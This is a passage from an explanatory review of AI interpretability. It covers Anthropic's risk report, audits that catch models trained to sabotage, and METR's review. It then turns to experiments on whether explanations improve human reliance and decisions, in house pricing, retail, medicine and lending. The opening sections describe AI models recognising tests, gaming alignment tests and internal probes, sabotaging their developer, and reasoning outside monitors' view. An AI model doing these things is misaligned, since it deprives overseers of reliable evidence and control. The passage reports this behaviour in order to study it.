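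Four moderate arguments can together make a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. A model that recognises tests could weaken at least two of the four arguments at once, because the assessment and the record of earlier models both depend partly on tests. The report lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic has some evidence that its audits work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an auditing agent five models to examine. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, the test supports the claim that current audits would catch open sabotage, but it doesn't show how well they would work on the models that Sheshadri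 and colleagues found hardest to audit.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards or to the models' training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would notice if the risk were higher. Based on examples that the public version leaves out, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

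The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents.

METR's reasoning offers a ground for trust that does not depend on anyone understanding the models. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its objectives are. But this ground weakens as models become more capable, and by METR's account neither the audits nor the monitoring is yet good enough to replace it.

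### Needed, but how much assurance?

Lindsey argues that interpretability is needed because of the same trend. Developers currently monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, a monitor that reads only text will miss more and more, and developers will need one that reads activations. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will shape a model, since attempts to improve Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings.

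Tools for auditing are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers. The original measures how much later parts of the model change when each number in an activation changes slightly, and averages the results over many tokens. Some tokens contribute mostly noise, so the new version sorts activations into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

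None of this amounts to the full understanding that interpretability researchers once aimed for. Lindsey says this was historically the team's goal, but its priorities have shifted towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring whether the solutions work. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Both teams still consider interpretability useful for safety, but neither is now counting mainly on understanding a model completely to prove it safe.

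An invented calculation shows how far partial tools fall short of high assurance. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden fault, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such faults 58% of the time, the best rate in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, then after a clean audit the chance of a fault is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

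On the hardest group of models, the tools succeeded 22% of the time on average, so an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a fault only to 8%. An audit would have to find 99% of faults to lower that chance to about 0.1%. The calculation also needs a detection rate for natural faults, which games with planted faults can't provide. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a tool tested on only one kind of model may create false confidence.

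Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training improved the model or taught it to game the tests. Examining the model's internals could in principle distinguish the two cases. But if developers train models against these internal readings, a model could learn to pass the internal test as well.

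Readings of a model's internals are already useful for flagging possible problems. If a reading suggests that the model is cheating, engineers can check the transcript, rerun the task or search the training data, and a false alarm wastes some of their time. When a reading shows nothing wrong, they have nothing specific to check and must rely on the tool's detection rate, but nobody knows that rate for faults that arise naturally.

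## House-price experiments and pooled studies: do explanations improve trust and decisions?

Auditors look for a model's faults before release, but most other people encounter the model later, when they must decide whether to follow its advice. If the argument about single outputs is right, an explanation should help them accept good advice and reject bad advice. Experimenters can test this by giving everyone the same advice but only some people an explanation.

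Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants used a model to help them estimate the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, including its floor area, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants saw either its full calculation or only its prediction. With one exception, the researchers chose flats for which both models gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

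The two-feature model was about as simple as a glass-box model can be:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

It prices a flat with one bathroom and 788 square feet at $878,000.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten flats and learned the true price of each. For each of twelve more flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. This let the researchers measure how well people predicted the model's output, how closely they followed it, and whether they noticed when a prediction was badly wrong.

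| Experiment | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary flats | Correcting its large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices (1,250 people) | Best with the open two-feature model | No difference between the open two-feature and hidden eight-feature models | Worse with open models |
| 2: Prices cut to a tenth (750) | Same result | Same result | Worse with open models |
| 3: Own estimate first (1,000) | Not measured | Same result | No difference |
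| 4: Two-feature models only (800) | Not measured | Not reported | Worse with the open model, unless a warning appeared |

The first result is expected, because anyone can work out the simple formula. But people who understood the model better did not follow it more closely. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average error in one of these experiments was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone, so participants would have done best to copy the model's answer.

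In the first two experiments, people who saw the open eight-feature model, which gave them the most information, were the worst at predicting its output, followed its advice least closely and made the largest errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but both experiments gave the same result.

### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The researchers put the model's large mistakes at the end of the test. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One invented flat had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which gives

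3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would price the same flat at $816,000 if it had only one bathroom. A sensible estimate for the flat with its extra bathrooms would be well below the model's price, and participants who saw only the prediction went further below it than those who saw the calculation. The flat was invented, so it had no true price to compare with their estimates, but the test also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. On that flat, participants who saw the calculation made larger errors than those who saw only the prediction, and participants with no model made the smallest errors.

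This is surprising, because the price per bathroom was on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the flat itself, and that people may also have stuck to a figure they had already written down. Those who could work out the formula had just predicted a price of about $1.5 million, while those with a hidden model had guessed lower because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout.

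The third experiment fits this account. Participants priced all twelve flats before they knew there would be a model, and the disadvantage of the open models disappeared. In the fourth, the researchers dropped the guessing step and told half the participants, in red text, that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The open model again made people worse at correcting the mistake when they did not see this message. When they did, results for the open and hidden models did not differ significantly, and estimates improved overall.

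Being able to read the model's formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who noticed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the test case around that fault. As with the pneumonia charts, people who had time to study the model and a reason to do so found the fault, while participants who had to price one flat after another missed it despite seeing the same numbers.

The experiments tested only lay people and used a single linear formula as the model. Participants received a flat fee, so a bad estimate did not reduce their pay. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, trust requires that a person stand to lose something, so the experiments measured reliance, not trust.

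### A readable algorithm in a fashion company

The stakes were higher at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Its employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared two algorithms that advised these employees. Brown describes both algorithms in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half the decisions, the advice came from a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks, which anyone in the job could follow. For the other half, it came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays, and that employees could not interpret.

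Employees accepted more of the unreadable model's advice and made better decisions with it. To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 people, ten of whom made these decisions. When the readable algorithm recommended something surprising, employees made up a story about how its inputs had led to the result, decided the algorithm was wrong, and overruled it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. According to Brown, when the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led to more empty shelves, lower sales and less revenue.

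Seeing the formula didn't help either group tell good advice from bad. It led the lay people who priced flats to follow bad advice, and these professionals to reject good advice. Experience may explain the difference. Someone who has stocked shops for years can often think of a reason why last week's sales were unusual, whereas few people on Mechanical Turk have their own views on how bathrooms affect the price of a Manhattan flat.

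The Tapestry experiment cannot separate the effect of readability from the effect of colleagues' endorsement, though. Employees knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the unreadable model, and in the interviews this emerged as a second reason for accepting its advice. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) describe a similar case from a project in Vienna, where residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. A detailed account of the tool's calculations did little to change their view of it. They trusted it largely because researchers had built it, rather than a profit-seeking company.

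Information about results may do more to persuade professionals than an explanation of how a tool works. The business school IESE reports that managers at the fashion chain Zara often overrode a pricing tool, especially when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara then gave them feedback on the revenue they had earned and made that feedback easier to interpret. The managers who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. Jacovi and colleagues would call this trust extrinsic because it is based on a track record.

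### Can a person and an AI together beat both?

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations help, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that in all seven for which they could list comparable figures, the AI alone did better than people who had its advice and explanations. In one of these studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own. An AI's help raised this to 74.6% by moving them towards the AI's answers, but the AI alone reached 87.0%.

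For accuracy, keeping a person in the process is worthwhile only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. To give explanations a fair chance, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than today's. It was right on 84% of the chosen reviews and 65% of the law questions, and people in a pilot study did slightly better on all three tasks.

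The researchers recruited 1,626 people, of whom about 100 in each condition passed a screening test and finished. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and further groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words that LIME selected or phrases that one of the researchers chose. For the law questions, it was a short argument in plain language. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, others also argued for its second choice, and an adaptive version added the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants earned money for each right answer, plus a bonus on the reviews for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

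On all three tasks, people helped by the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. For beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted answer scored 88%. No type of explanation was significantly better than showing the confidence figure on any task. Explanations written by a person did no better than LIME's.

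The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right on 84% of reviews, a gain of one point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the rest. On book reviews, however, explanations helped by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could see its mistakes there for themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to be careful.

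Participants still valued the best explanations, so a company that had only asked its users would have concluded that the explanations worked. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive explanations written by a person said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the law questions.

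### How trust can rise while accuracy stays flat

These results are less puzzling than they look, as a little arithmetic shows. Imagine a person and an AI who each answer 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Both are right on 74 questions and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 20, and because they are equally accurate, each is right on ten of those. If the person follows the AI in a fraction f of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, her score is

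74 + 10f + 10(1 − f) = 84

The f cancels out. An explanation that raises f from 20% to 90% greatly increases her reliance on the AI, and probably her stated trust, but her score stays the same because she replaces some of her own mistakes with an equal number of the AI's.

To do better, she must follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, f_R how often she follows it in those cases, and f_W how often she follows it in the others. Her accuracy on the disagreements is

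q · f_R + (1 − q)(1 − f_W)

With q at 50%, f_R at 70% and f_W at 50%, she gets 12 of the 20 disagreements right instead of 10, and her total rises to 86, above both her own score and the AI's. The improvement comes from the gap between f_R and f_W, which Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss is designed to capture. Explanations that raise f_R and f_W by the same amount don't widen that gap.

The formula also accounts for the earlier successes. If the AI is right in 80% of disagreements, raising both rates from 50% to 70% raises accuracy on those questions from 50% to 62%. A persuasive explanation can have this effect even if it contains no useful information. But indiscriminate reliance can't raise the person's accuracy above 80%, which she would reach by always deferring to the AI. As AI systems improve, q rises on many tasks, so explanations that merely persuade will look helpful in more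 experiments. A fair test must therefore report results separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

### What a gain of 0.09 means

The result of a single experiment may depend on its task, so researchers also combine the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. All of the studies measured how often people chose the right answer from a fixed set, so the meta-analysis doesn't cover tasks like estimating the price of a flat.

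The studies used different tasks, so their raw scores are not comparable. One percentage point may be a lot in one task and trivial in another. Haag therefore divided each difference between groups by the spread of individual scores:

g = (average with explanations − average in comparison group) / standard deviation

The full calculation also includes a small correction for studies with few participants. The pooled figure is an average that gives more weight to more precise studies.

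The table's third column translates the results into percentage points, assuming that individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person with explanations scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A value of 50% would mean no effect.

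| Comparison | g | Gain in points | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 5.2 | 64% |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.9 | 53% |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.5 | 51% |

The 0.52 estimate is weak evidence about explanations because it includes the benefit of the AI's advice itself. Only the second comparison isolates what explanations add. It includes 7,706 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.16, so even the upper end is small.

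Part of this small effect may come from weak studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether it had assigned people to groups at random, dropped participants afterwards or reported results selectively. The gain over AI alone was 0.05 in the seventeen studies with a low risk, 0.11 in the twelve that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk, so explanations appeared to work better in less careful studies. The 0.05 gain is not statistically significant. The interval around it reaches 0.14, so explanations may still have some effect, but a large average benefit is unlikely.

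An average near zero could hide large benefits in some settings and harm in others, so Haag compared types of explanation. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but the differences were not significant. About half of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15%, while the average rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. Most of the remaining conditions are therefore consistent with a small benefit. Haag suspects that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation, but too few studies reported the details needed to test this.

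Pooled results also support Bansal and colleagues' worry about combining people with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 on the same kind of scale. It tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI and to lose when the AI alone was better. Losses were typical in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Adding a human reviewer to an AI that is more accurate than the reviewer may therefore not improve accuracy, although a company may have legal or moral reasons to do so.

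### Trust by questionnaire and trust by behaviour

Explanations seem to do more for trust than for accuracy. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call the correlation moderate in their summary, but on the scale they use, correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak. Squaring 0.196 gives 0.038, so differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

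A correlation r can be converted to the scale that Haag used. For two groups of equal size,

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.392 / 0.981 ≈ 0.40

By this rough measure, the link between explanations and trust is more than four times as large as the gain in accuracy over AI alone. The comparison is loose because the two analyses cover different studies and a correlation does not show that the explanations caused the trust. For example, participants who rate both the explanations and their trust may rate both highly because they like the system.

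The figure's meaning also depends on how the studies measured trust. Sixty of the 90 used questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, note growing criticism that questionnaires are unreliable, open to bias and easy to misread. They prefer to measure what they call demonstrated trust, by watching whether people rely on the system when they have a choice.

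People's confidence in a model can differ from how closely they follow it. In the first experiment with flats, people who saw the open two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people who saw the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. In the second experiment, even the difference in confidence was not significant.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tried a more sensitive behavioural measure in their third experiment. Weight of advice shows how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's prediction:

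weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A person who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Someone who adopts the prediction has a weight of 1. The open two-feature model did not produce a significantly higher weight than the hidden eight-feature one. It also didn't matter whether the hidden model's predictions were labeled "Model" or "Human Expert".

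Behaviour measures reliance better than a questionnaire does, but it doesn't show whether the reliance was appropriate. For the flat with three bathrooms, for example, a weight of 1 would be the worst response. Atf and Lewis describe an experiment in which explanations increased people's trust in a model that judged factual claims, and increased it more for false claims than for true ones. They see a danger of overreliance in this, but if the model had correctly labelled those claims as false, people were right to trust it more.

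### Counterfactual explanations and house prices

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different for the model to give another answer. A lender might tell an applicant, "With an income £3,000 higher, you would have got the loan." Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores cannot reliably show whether a higher income would help the applicant. A counterfactual can, because it is found by searching for an input that changes the model's answer. However, it describes only one such input, and there may be many others.

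Röber and colleagues tested counterfactuals on another house-price task, with invented data modelled on the Dutch market. Each explanation showed how a house would have to change for the AI to predict a price €50,000 lower. If f(x) is the prediction for house x, the method looks for the house x′ that solves

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ f(x) − 50,000

The search could not change certain features, such as the postcode. It produced a single point, for example a house with 95 square metres of living space instead of 120. The researchers also tested a newer kind of explanation that gives a range for each feature, such as 85 to 95 square metres, chosen so that the AI's prediction drops by the required amount anywhere within the ranges. They expected ranges to help users understand better how the AI behaves in general.

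Each of the 236 participants received one of four treatments: no explanation, SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals or ranges. They first estimated the prices of 20 houses with the AI's prediction in view. For another 20, they guessed both the price and what the AI would predict. For the last 30, they chose whether to submit the AI's answer or their own, and good answers improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

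Only the group shown ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. Its estimates in the first part were closer to the true prices, and it handed more decisions to the AI in the last part. The groups shown SHAP scores and single-point counterfactuals also did better than the group without explanations, but not significantly. The differences between the three types of explanation were not significant either, so the data are too weak to support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other two.

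The extra reliance was partly justified, because participants tended to make larger errors when they trusted their own judgement than when they let the AI answer. There is less evidence that it came from understanding the AI. In the middle part of the experiment, people who had seen ranges were no better than the others at guessing what the AI would predict. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, every group chose the AI most of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference.

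Röber and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot settle whether the trust was warranted, because the AI was equally good for everyone. Jacovi and colleagues' test would require repeating the experiment with a worse AI to see whether people shown ranges rely on it less. If they relied on it as much as on the better AI, the ranges would have made them more trusting without making them better judges of the AI.

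## Biased models shown to clinicians and lenders: do explanations expose them?

In a randomised experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and other researchers at the University of Michigan showed American hospital clinicians a reasonably accurate diagnostic model and several deliberately biased ones. Röber and colleagues' experiment had not included a worse AI. Whether explanations expose bias mattered to regulators because the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

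### Heat maps over the bones

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states. Each read nine short descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that each of three diseases was a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. They assessed the first two patients without AI. For the next six, they saw a model's ratings of how likely each disease was. The standard model rated three of these patients and biased models rated the other three. Of the participants, 226 also saw heat maps of the X-rays, and 231 saw the ratings alone. The ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

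Researchers trained one biased model to predict age, then presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. It rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, and not the lungs. Clinicians who saw these maps had an obvious reason to ignore the rating, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how each kind of help changed that figure, in percentage points.

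| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, ratings only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, ratings only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician made nine judgements while seeing a biased model's ratings, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per person. Most of the extra mistakes were diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have. The heat maps reduced the loss by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. Even a reduction of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI.

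The experiment was an online survey without real patients, and its participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34. Its design otherwise favored explanations. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the biased models' heat maps to be obvious, highlighting only areas unrelated to the disease, and that the result surprised them. Clinicians on a busy ward might do worse. According to an editorial published with the study and quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, time pressure is likely to compound such errors.

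### What a user needs in order to spot a bias

Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. This takes at least three steps, and the study did not measure how many clinicians managed each one.

A clinician needs to know that the bright areas of the map mark what influenced the model. If she takes them for signs of disease, she will read the map as further evidence for the diagnosis. She is also unlikely to look for a bias she has never heard of. According to AuntMinnieEurope, 66.7% of the participants did not know that an AI model could be biased by patients' demographics.

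A clinician must also know what the heat map should highlight. That was easy for pneumonia, which every clinician knows affects the lungs, but many biases don't make the map highlight the wrong area. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior researchers, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model might learn that women are at lower risk. If its heat map highlighted the heart, a cardiologist would see nothing wrong. Proxies can also hide bias in tabular data. For a loan experiment, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) created data in which an applicant's university was related to gender, and wrote a notice telling participants so. Without such a notice, an explanation that lists "university" looks harmless.

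Finally, she has to look at the map and let it change her answer. A little arithmetic shows how quickly these requirements add up. If each of the three steps succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed in

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%

of cases. The heat maps undid about a fifth of the damage (2.3 points out of 11.3), so their poor result doesn't require clinicians to have been especially careless or ignorant.

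Medical experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

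Explanations can also make wrong advice more harmful. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The average effect was therefore

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points

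A biased model, however, concentrates its mistakes on one group. Suppose that a model is right for only 30% of patients over 80 and that the two effects stay the same. For those patients, explanations would change accuracy by

0.30 × 6.3 − 0.70 × 4.9 ≈ −1.5 points

A hospital that measured only the average effect could conclude that explanations helped even when they made care worse for patients the model already served badly.

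### Lenders who preferred not to know

An explanation that names race or sex is much easier to understand than the highlighted bones clinicians had to interpret, but it has no effect on someone who declines to read it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, the Harvard economist Chan (2026) tested how often people decline.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They reviewed pairs of real requests for $10,000 from unemployed borrowers. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or overrule it and approve both loans. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of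 $0.50, while others received a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment.

In *Explanations on Mute*, a study from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it. Paying participants when loans were repaid made them more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

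They might simply have wanted to save time, so Chan varied what the explanation could reveal. His preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), describes a version in which borrowers' profiles differed by odd or even phone number instead of by race and gender. In this version, the two pay groups skipped explanations at nearly the same rate. The difference between the groups also faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial. People who stood to gain from repayment thus seem to have specifically avoided learning that the profitable choice might be discriminatory.

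The fullest explanation used SHAP to show how the borrower's finances, race and gender had contributed to the high-risk rating. When it revealed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy did not account for the change, so they were probably objecting to unfairness. Most participants who were shown the bias still did not overrule the AI.

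Other participants could pay to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. They imposed 51% higher penalties on people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. Many people evidently think this choice deserves blame, although it is common.

The participants were not professional lenders, and a dollar is a small incentive. Real loan officers have more to gain from repayment but also more to fear from a discrimination lawsuit, so the experiment can't show how often they would skip explanations.

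In a second experiment, which did not involve fairness, Chan found a different reason why people neglect explanations. Participants considered a loan that an AI had rated as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and said how much they would pay to learn whether this employment gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would probably be too pessimistic. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through the reasoning.

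### The "false hope" argument

Two years before the *JAMA* study, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanations were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They accepted that explanation methods can be useful for understanding how a model behaves in general. For one patient, however, the user often cannot check whether the explanation makes sense, so she relies on intuition. If a heat map covers the cloudy part of a lung, she assumes that the model responded to the cloudiness, as she would. The model may have responded to something else in the same place, so the explanation reassures her without good reason. The paper concluded that developers and hospitals should concentrate on thorough validation instead.

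Ghassemi's earlier research suggests that scepticism would not protect clinicians either. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes work she presented in 2020, in which experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but that advice influenced their decisions as much as it influenced those of novices.

Later evidence mostly supports the argument for images. In 2022, researchers who had assessed heat maps for chest X-rays said in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". In the *JAMA* study, clinicians followed the biased ratings even though the maps gave a useful warning. Validation would easily have exposed the age-based model, but only if someone had thought to divide the results by age. They would then have seen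 high pneumonia ratings for patients over 80 who did not have pneumonia.

In response, Cinà, Röber and colleagues argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that this argument applies mainly to images, where nobody can be sure that the model recognised the same thing in a highlighted area as the doctor did. Each feature in a health record has a clear meaning, so if an explanation singles out a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction. The pneumonia rule about asthma supports their view, since any doctor could see that it was wrong. But clear features help only if the explanation is faithful to the model, and LIME missed about half of the most important features in the heart-attack model, which also used tabular data.

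Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, because a hospital can demand both. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. Explanations can help developers discard medically implausible models before a trial begins and choose which patient characteristics to balance between the trial groups.

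The two sides disagree less on this point than their titles suggest. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi herself recommended using explanations to audit and monitor models. Unlike a clinician seeing one patient, a developer who sees the bones highlighted on many maps can test whether the model's ratings depend on age and, if they do, retrain the model or try to remove the bias from inside it.

### Would training or better displays help?

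Training is the usual remedy for users' mistakes. Cinà and colleagues point out that many researchers misuse p-values, a standard measure of statistical evidence, yet few people would give up significance tests for that reason. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, and European rules already regulate training for medical devices. The clinicians in the *JAMA* study received no course in reading heat maps, but these examples don't show that one would have helped them.

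The Michigan team later tested a different display in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), replacing the AI's wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". They tested 259 clinicians on patients with the same three possible diseases. The table covers the judgements on which the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few on which the researchers hid a correct prediction to make the system more realistic.

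| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatment withheld | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message in place of wrong predictions | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians withheld needed treatment as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. All of them had ticked a box to confirm that the message shown in place of a prediction did not indicate whether the disease was present. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent, or focused on the diseases that still had predictions. In respiratory failure, withholding treatment may do more harm than giving too much. The method also requires a way to identify wrong predictions. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to do this, but a hospital could not.

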